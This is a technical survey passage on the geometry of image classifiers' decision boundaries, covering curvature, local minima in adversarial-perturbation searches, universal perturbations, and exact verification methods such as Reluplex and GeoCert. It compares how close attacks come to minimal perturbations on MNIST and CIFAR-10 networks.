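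The point is a local minimum if kD is below 1 in every sideways direction. If kD is above 1 in even one direction, a step that way brings the search closer to the original. This happens only if the boundary curves around the original more tightly than a sphere of radius D, so it never happens where the boundary is flat or bulges toward the original.

For example, let the original input be (0, 0), and let the region with the original label be an ellipse around it that extends 1 along a and 2 along b. At the boundary point (0, 2), the normal passes through the original input, but the curvature is 2, so kD = 4. A sideways move of 0.2 along the boundary shortens the perturbation from 2 to 1.97, and further moves lead to (1, 0), at a distance of 1. The curvature there is 0.25, so kD = 0.25 and the point is a local minimum.

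A perturbation can thus be parallel to the boundary's normal without being locally minimal. Chen and colleagues' convergence proof for HopSkipJump establishes only this alignment, which is necessary but not sufficient for a local minimum. A Brendel–Bethge step from exactly (0, 2) would also stay there, because no point on the tangent line is closer to the original. But after even the slightest sideways displacement, the attack follows the gradient away from (0, 2).

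Random steps work less well at such points. A random sideways step is spread across all n − 1 directions, so the squared distance changes on average by u²(1 − k̄D), where k̄ is the mean of the principal curvatures. If kD is 4 in one direction and 0 in the other 3,070, almost every random step lengthens the perturbation, although a step in the right direction would shorten it. The Boundary Attack can therefore stop at a point that isn't a local minimum.

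If the perturbation is at an angle φ to the normal, a sideways step toward the original changes the squared distance by about

−2uD sin φ + u²(1 − kD cos φ).

The first term is negative, so a short enough step shrinks the perturbation whatever the curvature. Curvature determines how long the step can be. When 1 − kD cos φ is positive, the best length is roughly D sin φ / (1 − kD cos φ), which is shorter if the adversarial region bulges toward the original.

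Unless the limits on pixel values interfere, kD can't exceed 1 in any direction at the nearest adversarial example, because if it did, an even nearer one would lie right beside it. Curvature measured at the nearest boundary points therefore can't be used to estimate how often searches stop too early elsewhere.

Many image networks use ReLU, which gives them a decision boundary made of flat pieces joined at creases. A local minimum of the distance to the original image can then lie on a crease that points toward the original, even if neither adjoining piece has a normal at that point that passes through the original. To measure curvature in such networks, researchers compare gradients a small distance apart, which in effect treats the creases as gentle bends.

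### Connected regions and the detours between minima

One cannot tell from the boundary's curvature whether a path leads from a local minimum to a nearer adversarial example elsewhere. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between points with the same label in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. The first point was always a photograph. The second was another photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else adversarially perturbed to get that label, or random noise perturbed in the same way. They tested 1,000 pairs of each kind.

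The algorithm first checks the midpoint of the line between the two points. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm adds the smallest perturbation it can find that restores the shared label. It then samples points along the two resulting segments and, if any sampled point has a different label, repeats the procedure on each segment.

It found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. A random mixture of two ordinary photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The regions therefore seem to be connected but not convex. The evidence is good for the points tested, but sampling along a segment can miss a thin gap, and testing 3,000 pairs on one network can't rule out small isolated pockets.

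A local search can get stuck even when the adversarial region is connected, because the path to a closer example may first lead away from the original. In the two-pixel example with a third class, an input is adversarial if 3a + 4b is at least 10 or if a is at most −1.5. These two parts of the region overlap, and every adversarial path from the local minimum at (1.2, 1.6) to the closest point, (−1.5, 0), passes through the overlap. The point in the overlap closest to the original is about (−1.5, 3.63), so the distance has to rise from 2.00 to at least 3.92 before it can fall to 1.50, and a search that accepts only shorter perturbations cannot follow such a path.

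### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues also measured principal curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network. For each of 1,000 validation images, they went to the closest boundary point they could find. The large majority of principal curvatures there were close to zero. A small number were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones predominated. Their detection algorithm subtracts the current class's score from the other class's, so negative has the same meaning as here: the adversarial region bulges toward the original. (One of their tables gives the opposite signs, but the text and the algorithm agree.)

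The boundary curved in largely the same directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions from 100 training images and tested the combined set at boundary points near 1,000 new images. The boundary bent far more along these directions than along random ones. When displayed as images, the directions look like small patches of stripes.

They then took the 200 most important shared directions for each network and measured how much of various changes to an image lay within the space these directions span. The table gives the length of the part of each change inside that space as a share of the change's total length.

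| Change to the image | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise is what we would expect by chance, since projecting a random vector onto 200 of 3,072 dimensions keeps about √(200/3,072), or 0.26, of its length. Adversarial perturbations lie in this space far more than expected by chance, but not entirely. For LeNet, the space contains only about 41% of a perturbation's squared length. The difference between two ordinary images lies almost entirely outside the curved directions, which is consistent with the nearly straight paths between images of the same class.

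Perturbations have large components along the curved directions, even though the perturbation to the closest boundary point follows the normal, which is at right angles to the curved directions there. Moving along a curved direction turns the normal toward or away from that direction, while moving along a flat direction leaves the normal unchanged. If different images share the same curved directions, those directions can therefore make up a large part of the normals near other images.

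This could help a label-only search. The earlier formula for flat boundaries gives a cosine of about 0.14 between the true normal and an estimate from 100 probes in all 3,072 dimensions. If the normal has 0.64 of its length in a space of 200 dimensions, 100 probes within that space give a cosine of about 0.31. The attacker would need to know the space beforehand, perhaps from another network.

Fawzi and colleagues also used the tendency toward negative curvature to detect adversarial examples. If the adversarial region bulges toward the original image, the boundary curves around the adversarial example, so the average curvature changes sign when the input is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the sign was as expected for 93% to 97% of original and perturbed images. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, detection with the best threshold was more than 95% accurate, but it worsened when the perturbations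 were made two or five times as long. The method also recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

Even a very slight average curvature in the boundary can affect how random noise changes labels, because noise of length r added near a boundary point barely moves the input along the normal. Roughly a share Φ(−k̄r√n/2) of noisy copies returns to the original class, where k̄ is the mean curvature and n is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise of length 0.1, a mean curvature of −0.09 is enough to return 60% of them. A circle with that much curvature has a radius of 11, about 70 times the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation in Morimoto and colleagues' tests. A boundary can therefore look flat at the scale of the perturbation and still produce the bias they found with their noise vote.

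### Perturbations that work for many images

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the positively curved directions to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change the labels of most images they are added to. It uses the same sign convention as here and illustrates positive curvature with a boundary that lies inside a disc of radius 1/κ, where κ is the curvature.

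A perturbation at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary never crosses a flat boundary, because it runs parallel to it. If the boundary curves around the original with curvature k, the perturbation crosses it at a distance of about √(2D/k − D²), where D is the minimal distance to the boundary, as long as the curvature stays about the same that far out. With kD = 0.1, this is about 4.4D, compared with about 55D for a random direction on CIFAR-10. When many images share the same positively curved directions, one perturbation can be adversarial for all of them.

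Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such directions for LeNet on CIFAR-10 using 100 training images. Random combinations of the most curved ones changed the labels LeNet assigned to nearly 85% of validation images. These perturbations were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations changed a similar share of labels but needed at least 2,000 training images. The curved directions of LeNet and Network in Network partly overlapped.

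Perturbations of this kind could be much better starting points for a local search than random noise, but they can usually still be made smaller. If the curvature stays constant, a perturbation at right angles to the shortest path is as short as the minimal one only when kD = 1. When kD = 0.5, it is about 1.7 times as long.

### The same directions for classification and attack

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what networks use the curved directions for. For each class, they used DeepFool to push images from other classes to the boundary, then averaged the second derivatives of the score difference at the points they reached. The score difference is the target class's score minus the source class's, so positive curvature again means the boundary wraps around the source image.

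Adding or subtracting enough of a positively curved direction moved most images into the class associated with that direction. In one example, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer changed its predicted class to "frog". Negatively curved directions moved images out of their class, and flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range of perturbation lengths. The effect of a direction also depended little on the rest of the image, so each direction contributed a roughly separate term to the class score.

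Jetley and colleagues tested whether ordinary classification depends on these directions by keeping only the part of each image that lay within a chosen set of directions. In many cases, a relatively small number of highly curved directions gave nearly full accuracy, while the same number of flat directions gave much lower accuracy. Perturbations from DeepFool and the Fast Gradient Sign Method were also concentrated in the directions most useful for classification. DeepFool needed much longer perturbations when restricted to the less useful directions.

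Jetley and colleagues conclude that a network can't lose its sensitivity to these directions without losing accuracy. They tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels on a side and enlarging them again before classification. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and DeepFool perturbations made for the unmodified network changed only 33% of the labels. Doubling the perturbations' norm raised this to 77%, and multiplying it by ten, to about 2% of the images' norm, raised it to 98%. Slightly larger perturbations therefore overcame most of the apparent protection.

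The experiments show less clearly that curvature itself is the cause. Jetley and colleagues got similar accuracy curves when they took the main directions from a collection of DeepFool perturbations, without measuring curvature. The important property may be how strongly the scores change along a direction, with curvature as a consequence. Their curvature measurements are also approximate, because they used finite differences for ReLU networks and didn't restrict the second derivatives to directions along the boundary.

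### How many directions reach the boundary

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the orthogonal directions in which an image has adversarial examples. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the image, a perturbation of length ε reaches it only if the cosine of its angle with the boundary's normal is at least D/ε. The squared cosines of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of these directions can reach the boundary. This allows up to four directions when ε is twice D, and up to a hundred when ε is ten times D.

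Tramèr and colleagues constructed the largest possible set of such directions around the gradient of the loss and tested each on MNIST, with perturbations of L2 length 5. They then checked which directions also fooled a second network, and tried random perturbations in the space that the successful directions span.

| Networks | Successful directions | Successful on second network too | Random perturbations that fool the first | Random perturbations that fool the second |
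|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

These numbers depend heavily on the length limit. In Schott and colleagues' experiments, the Boundary Attack reached a median L2 distance of 1.2 on a convolutional MNIST network. With D = 1.2, a flat boundary would allow 17 directions at length 5, close to the 15.2 found here, though on a different network. At length 2.4, it would allow only four.

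The random perturbations probably don't come from the whole space either. Near a flat boundary, at least half of the vectors in any such space point away from the boundary, so a 99% success rate suggests that Tramèr and colleagues combined the directions using only positive weights. The adversarial examples would then fill a cone around the gradient.

Other tests in the same paper support the idea that the boundary is nearly flat on MNIST. For 93% of the test digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an adversarial example within the region around the original where their ReLU network is exactly linear, so the piece of the boundary inside that region is flat. When they used a smooth activation function instead, the second derivatives of the loss were small and the best perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient. The best perturbation at right angles to the gradient wasn't adversarial.

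They also compared the boundaries of different networks. In the direction of the gradient, the average distance to a fully connected network's boundary was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 nearer or farther. The difference was 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training. An adversarial example that is somewhat past one network's boundary is therefore often a usable starting point for a search on another.

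Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, object to how Tramèr and colleagues counted directions, because clipping pixels to their permitted range changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction for 100 MNIST digits, no two clipped perturbations were exactly at right angles. The objection also applies to He and colleagues' 784 directions on MNIST. It weakens the exact counts, but clipped perturbations can span many dimensions without being at right angles.

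Their own method enforces the pixel range during the search. It searches for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and continues until it has 50. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The table shows the share of images for which the first and tenth perturbations had an L2 length at or below a given value.

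| Training | Perturbation | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | first | 46% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | tenth | 12% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | first | 5% | 12% | 28% | 60% | 97% |
| Adversarial | tenth | 0% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 81% |

The search found 50 perturbations for every image, all at right angles to each other. Finding this many is harder than in the construction that Tramèr and colleagues used, where all the directions lean toward the gradient. With a single flat boundary, an exact search would stop after the first perturbation, because every direction at right angles to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. Flat boundaries with all nine wrong classes would allow at most nine perturbations. Finding 50 therefore suggests that the boundary bends around the original image in some directions. However, the count doesn't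 directly measure curvature, because if the first perturbation misses the exact normal, later ones can still move along the part of the normal it missed.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close throughout large, continuous subspaces. They sampled random directions within the space of the perturbations they had found, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. But they left out directions that reached the limits on pixel values before the boundary. On the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the samples, which is unsurprising if about half pointed away from the boundary. The result describes the directions that reach the boundary within the permitted range, and is much weaker evidence about the space as a whole.

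### More curvature near adversarial examples than between photographs

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and compared boundary points between a test image and an adversarial version of it with boundary points between two test images. At each point, they described the boundary as the graph of a function and computed its principal curvatures from that function's derivatives. Both ResNet-50 networks used ELU, a smooth activation function, so second derivatives exist and finite differences are unnecessary.

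They describe a boundary with positive curvature as "bowing inward towards" the input, which could mean that it wraps around the input or bulges toward it. But they add that the closest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary (kD < 1). This condition makes sense only if positive curvature means wrapping around, as it does here.

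The mean curvature of the decision boundary was greater between a test image and an adversarial image than between two test images. "Greater" must refer to magnitude, because the means for the ordinary network tended to be negative. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary bent more within the space of the adversarial perturbations than within random spaces.

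This doesn't conflict with the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues reported, because a boundary can be flat in most directions near an adversarial example and still be more curved there than it is between two photographs. Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary only at the points closest to natural images, and found a few curved directions among thousands of flat ones. Paiton and colleagues also found little curvature in random spaces and more in adversarial ones, with the same tendency toward negative values. They added a comparison with the boundary between two photographs.

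Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in earlier work. They tested several on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. A formula from Poole and colleagues had an average error of exactly 1/(nr) for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions. One extra zero among otherwise correct curvatures would produce this error, which hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis did far worse, with errors of up to 150,000. It omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula, but if their code did scale the gradient, their results should be sound apart from one extra zero curvature.

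The new measurements also have limits. The main text mentions 50 boundary points, but the appendix describes ten adversarial directions for each of 50 images, which would make 500. Either way, points for the same image aren't independent. A check on a larger network, a WideResNet-70, gave similar curvatures but covered only ten images. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work, although most of the attacks in the earlier sections were tested on such networks. Neither they nor Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary where a local search had stopped, which would show directly how often kD exceeds 1 there.

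Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places that Paiton and colleagues measured. A flatter boundary isn't necessarily easier to search, because the condition for a local minimum depends on the product of curvature and distance, kD. According to the table, the typical distance to the boundary was seven or eight times as large after adversarial training, so if curvature fell by the same factor, kD would stay the same. Adversarial training also made the wrong labels around the test images more varied for eight of the ten original classes on ResNet-50 and six of ten on WideResNet-70. Each additional class nearby adds a piece of boundary that can have its own local minimum.

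## How near local search comes to the closest adversarial example

Curvature can confirm that a search has reached a local minimum, but a closer adversarial example may still exist elsewhere. For small ReLU networks, a solver can find the closest adversarial example, so researchers can measure how much farther away the search's result is.

### Halving the interval with a solver

A ReLU network computes a linear function as long as none of its neurons switches on or off. The solver Reluplex exploits this. Given an original input, a wrong label and a distance, it either returns an input within that distance that has the wrong label or proves that none exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used it to test the Carlini–Wagner attack:

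1. The attack supplies an adversarial example. Its distance from the original is the upper end of an interval, and zero is the lower end.
2. Reluplex looks for an adversarial example within the distance at the middle of the interval.
3. If it returns one, the upper end moves down to the new example's distance. If it proves that there is none, the lower end moves up to the middle.
4. The procedure repeats the last two steps until the interval is shorter than 0.001.

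This resembles the binary search on the line back to the original, but each solver call checks every direction at once, so the search can't end at the wrong crossing. Each call is slow, and fewer are needed from a closer starting point. Six calls are enough from a distance of 0.042, and starting twice as far away takes one more.

The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues took ten images and searched for each of the nine wrong labels, for 90 runs per setting. They measured distance in L-infinity and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table covers only the runs that finished, and the last column averages the percentages from individual runs.

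| Network and distance | Runs finished | Carlini–Wagner | Exact minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

A reduction of 11.6% means the attack's perturbation was about 13% longer than necessary. This figure is better supported for the network with adversarial training, where nine runs in ten finished. On the ordinary network, the true gap is unknown for the 52 unfinished runs. These had started about 0.078 from the original on average, nearly twice as far as the finished ones. Six runs are too few to support the 34.9%.

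The attack did much worse than average in many cases, where the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for other targets of the same image. In the most extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example for most targets, then settled in a worse local minimum.

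They also tried to get the attack out of such minima. When they first took a small step from the original toward the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Random steps before the descent helped little. They give no figures for either test, but the difference is plausible. In 784 dimensions, even a random step ten times as long as the guided one would usually cover less than half as much distance in the right direction. The guided step explains why the attack fails, but an attacker can't use it without already knowing where the true minimum is.

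Such errors may affect comparisons between networks less than they affect the distances themselves. In the 35 L-infinity runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average Carlini–Wagner distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so the attack overestimated both networks' robustness by a similar proportion. In 7 of the 35 runs, however, the exact minimum was smaller after adversarial training.

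### Exact L2 distances on two small networks

The Reluplex results don't show how close searches come in L2 or L0. For L2, Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, computed exact minima with mixed-integer programming. This method represents each neuron by a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once all these variables are fixed, finding the nearest adversarial example is a convex problem. A known adversarial example also helps, because the solver can discard any combination of settings that provably can't give a shorter perturbation.

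Croce and Hein used the first 50 MNIST test images and two networks, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. The table shows how much longer each attack's perturbations were than the exact minimum. L-BFGS is the penalty method that Szegedy and colleagues used, and the linear-region search is Croce and Hein's own attack.

| Attack | 50 neurons, average | 50 neurons, worst image | 65 neurons, average | 65 neurons, worst image |
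|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 12% | 61% | 14% | 60% |
| L-BFGS | 27% | 129% | 2% | 35% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 45% | 7% | 45% |
| Linear-region search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is the same as in L-infinity. On the smaller network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations close to the minimum size for about 70% of the images and noticeably larger than the minimum for the rest. Its average gap is smaller than the 13% in L-infinity, but the distance measure may not be the reason, because Croce and Hein used different networks and accepted any wrong label, whereas Carlini and colleagues required a particular one.

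The linear-region search found the exact minimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other, while mixed-integer programming took more than 1,000 seconds. Croce and Hein acknowledge that their implementation of the exact method may have been slower than necessary.

### Working outward from the original

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced, finds exact minima by exploring the linear regions of a ReLU network. A neuron switches on or off at each wall between two regions. GeoCert works as follows:

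1. It lists the walls of the region that contains the original, together with any pieces of decision boundary inside it, and computes each one's distance from the original.
2. It takes the nearest item from the list. If this is a piece of decision boundary, its distance is the exact minimum and the search ends.
3. If it is an ordinary wall, GeoCert adds the walls and boundary pieces of the region behind it to the list and returns to the second step.

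A network with a single neuron can reproduce the two-pixel example with a third class. The original class always scores 0, the second class scores 3a + 4b − 10, and the third scores max(0, −a − 0.5) − 1. The second class outscores the original when 3a + 4b > 10, and the third does when a < −1.5. The neuron is active when a < −0.5, so the network has two linear regions with a boundary at a = −0.5.

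The third class's score has no gradient at the original input, (0, 0), so a gradient attack moves toward the second class and ends at (1.2, 1.6), 2.00 away. GeoCert's list starts with that piece of the second class's boundary and the wall, which is 0.5 away. GeoCert takes the wall first and finds the third class's boundary behind it, at a distance of 1.50. That boundary is now the nearest item on the list, so 1.50 is the exact minimum distance.

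The distance to the nearest item on the list is always a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example, so GeoCert gives a proven bound even if it runs out of time. If an adversarial example is already known at distance U, GeoCert can ignore every wall farther away than U and every neuron that can't switch within that distance. Reducing U with a local search first means the proof takes less computation.

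Searching the original's own region is sometimes enough to find the closest adversarial example. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the decision boundary inside that region is at least as close to the original as the region's nearest wall, the distance to the boundary is the exact minimum. If the wall is closer, as in the example above, the distance to the wall is only a lower bound on the minimum. The adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues found inside the original's own region were not necessarily the nearest, because a wall may have been closer.

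The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the work with LayerCert, which examines regions one network layer at a time. The first layer divides the input space into large regions, and each later layer divides these further. If a quick calculation shows that a large region contains no decision boundary, LayerCert can skip the smaller regions inside it. They prove that even a basic version solves fewer and smaller convex problems than GeoCert if both rank regions by distance. They also report that GeoCert obtains higher lower bounds than mixed-integer programming when time is limited.

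### Searching the regions near a known example

The linear-region search checks only some of the regions, so it does not prove that the adversarial example it finds is the closest. It starts from DeepFool's adversarial example and uses a binary search to move it back to the decision boundary. After checking the region that contains the original input, it draws random points around the closest adversarial example found so far. For each point, it solves for the nearest adversarial example to the original within the linear region containing that point. If this example is closer than the best so far, it becomes the new center of the search.

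Croce and Hein don't move from each region to its neighbor because, they explain, the best point in a region usually lies where many walls meet, which leaves too many neighboring regions to check. Their random points can lie as far from the current example as that example lies from the original, and later rounds reduce this limit to a half and then a third of that distance. The search also draws points around other examples whose perturbations are up to 1.5 times as long as the best one. It checks at most 1,531 points per image.

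A random point can be useful even if it has the original label. In the one-neuron network, suppose that the search is at (1.2, 1.6) and draws the point (−0.6, 1.2), which isn't adversarial. The Boundary Attack would reject this point. But because the point lies behind the wall at a = −0.5, the linear-region search solves for the nearest adversarial example there and jumps to (−1.5, 0), without following the long detour through the adversarial region.

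Croce and Hein then tested 18 larger networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. For most networks, the linear-region search considerably shortened DeepFool's perturbations, which had been 5% to 111% longer on average than the final ones. Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 1.3% to 9.0% longer on average than the search's for 16 of the 18 networks, and slightly shorter for the other two. On individual images, either method could be far better. In one case, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was only 27% as long as the search's. On the deeper networks, the search was limited to the wrong class that DeepFool had found, which may explain some of the cases where it did worse.

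### Continuing from an earlier result

If the linear-region search had reached the true minimum, running it again from its own result would not shorten the perturbation. Croce and Hein reran it on a one-layer MNIST network with adversarial training, using the 79 images for which the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was more than 5% shorter than the search's. The table compares the two methods after each stage. A ratio below 1 means that the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was still shorter.

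| Stage | Carlini–Wagner length divided by search length, average | Images where the search was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool start, after binary search | 0.51 | 0 of 79 |
| First run | 0.87 | 0 of 79 |
| Second run | 0.91 | 15 of 79 |
| Fourth run | 0.91 | 18 of 79 |
| Seventh run | 0.93 | 24 of 79 |

The first run gave most of the improvement, and most later runs gained less than 1% on average. A late run could still help individual images a lot, and one perturbation was 46% longer before the fifth run than after it. Small average gains are therefore weak evidence that the search has finished improving every image. After seven runs, the Carlini–Wagner attack still found a smaller perturbation on 55 of the 79 images, so the exact results on networks with 50 and 65 neurons don't carry over to this network. These 79 images were selected because the search had done badly on them. On the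 full set of 1,000 images, it had beaten the Carlini–Wagner attack on 83% after one run.

### More iterations or more starting points

An attacker with extra time can run one search for longer or start several from different places. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared both options in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for either 10,000 or 100,000 iterations, and projected gradient descent from either one starting point or 10,000 random ones around the original image.

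They also improved the linear-region search, and the new version needs no other attack. For each of several wrong classes, it starts from the training image of that class closest to the original and moves back toward the original by binary search. It used five starting points on MNIST, 15 on traffic signs and three on CIFAR-10, and checked 400 or 500 regions from each. It also drops a region as soon as a lower bound shows that it can't improve the result.

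The table shows the share of 500 test images that each network still classified correctly when the attack could use perturbations up to the stated L2 length. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Network and L2 limit | Projected gradient, 1 start | Projected gradient, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 10,000 iterations | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Linear-region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
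| MNIST, ordinary, 1.5 | 16.8% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| MNIST, trained for L2, 2.5 | 46.8% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, trained for L-infinity, 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary, 0.6 | 29.8% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 0.2 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 43.4% |

Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for ten times as many iterations hardly improved it on any of these networks. New starting points improved projected gradient descent on all of them, by anywhere from two percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 28 on the MNIST network trained for L-infinity. Carlini and colleagues' finding that random steps help little therefore doesn't hold for every network, at least when an attacker can take thousands of such steps.

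Even with 10,000 starts, projected gradient descent left more than half of the digits correctly classified on the network trained for L-infinity, while the linear-region search found adversarial examples within the same distance for nearly all of them. Sparse gradient attacks had failed on this kind of network too. The linear-region search differs from projected gradient descent in both its starting points and its steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the starting points alone contributed.

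Croce and colleagues also varied how the search draws its random points. On the ordinary MNIST and traffic-sign networks, nearly all settings gave almost the same median, mean and maximum distance. As with the ten Boundary Attack runs on one image, this shows that the method is stable but not that it reaches the minimum.

Restarts help Fast Adaptive Boundary, the 2020 attack that steps back across the boundary, most where it does worst. In L2, Croce and Hein found that using 100 restarts instead of ten barely changed its average result but cut its largest shortfall against the best attack in the test from 8.4 to 1.6 percentage points. In L1, the extra restarts reduced the average share of correctly classified images from 33.3% to 29.5%. Running 100 restarts took about ten times as long. With 100 restarts, the attack also beat the improved linear-region search in L2 by an average of 1.4 percentage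 points.

### Distance estimates with a proven error

An estimate with a limit on its error is a cheaper alternative to an exact minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, compute one gradient at the original input for each wrong class. They then follow it in a straight line until that class overtakes the original one. The shortest of these lines has length t, which is an upper bound on the minimal L2 distance d. They prove that if the original is close enough to the boundary and the network is smooth, then

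t/ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is a chosen factor between √2 and 2. With ρ = 1.46 and t = 0.30, for example, the minimum lies between about 0.21 and 0.30.

The condition "close enough" is strict. Let G be the smallest gradient length near the boundary and H the largest second derivative there. The widest zone the proof guarantees has ρ ≈ 1.46 and extends about 0.13G/H from the boundary. The boundary's curvature k can't exceed H/G, so kd is at most 0.13 in this zone, far below 1, the value at which a perturbation along the normal can stop being a local minimum. The proof therefore covers only images whose nearby boundary is almost flat at the scale of the perturbation.

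Nobody knows G and H exactly for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimate the width of the zone from test images. They use four networks, including a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Their "ground truth" is the shortest perturbation found by a penalty method, DeepFool and DDN, which is only an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. The estimated zones contain 11% to 16% of the images they tested. Even there, t/ρ was larger than the shortest known perturbation for 0.1% to 0.5% of the images, so it wasn't a valid lower bound for them. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee the bound when the zone is estimated.

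The straight line is a worse estimate farther from the boundary. On average over the tested images, t was 25% longer than the shortest known perturbation on MNIST and 71% longer on CIFAR-10. DDN is a strong attack, but used alone it also produced perturbations that were 10% to 19% longer on average than the best of the three methods.

### Results on larger networks

The exact results above all come from networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which are smaller than those used in practice. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that exact methods don't scale to the large networks in common use. The gaps of 3% to 13% were measured on small MNIST networks, so they don't indicate how much longer than the minimum a perturbation found on an ImageNet network may be.

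Croce and colleagues ran the linear-region search on larger networks, up to a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 2.88 million units. On 100 images, the search and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts were within three percentage points of each other at every L2 limit. But the search is slow. It took 150 hours for 500 images on a CIFAR-10 network with about 375,000 units, while the Carlini–Wagner attack with 100,000 iterations did about as well in 55 hours. Croce and Hein left the search out of their later tests on Restricted ImageNet because it hardly scales to networks of that size.

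The search also requires a piecewise linear network. To attack the large residual network, Croce and colleagues had to replace a step that rescales each image by its own brightness variation, because that step isn't linear. Vision transformers have similar rescaling steps inside the network and attention layers that multiply computed values by one another, so neither GeoCert nor the linear-region search applies to them without changes. The practical reference for such networks is still the shortest perturbation found across many attacks, like the frontier that Scionis and colleagues used in 2026.
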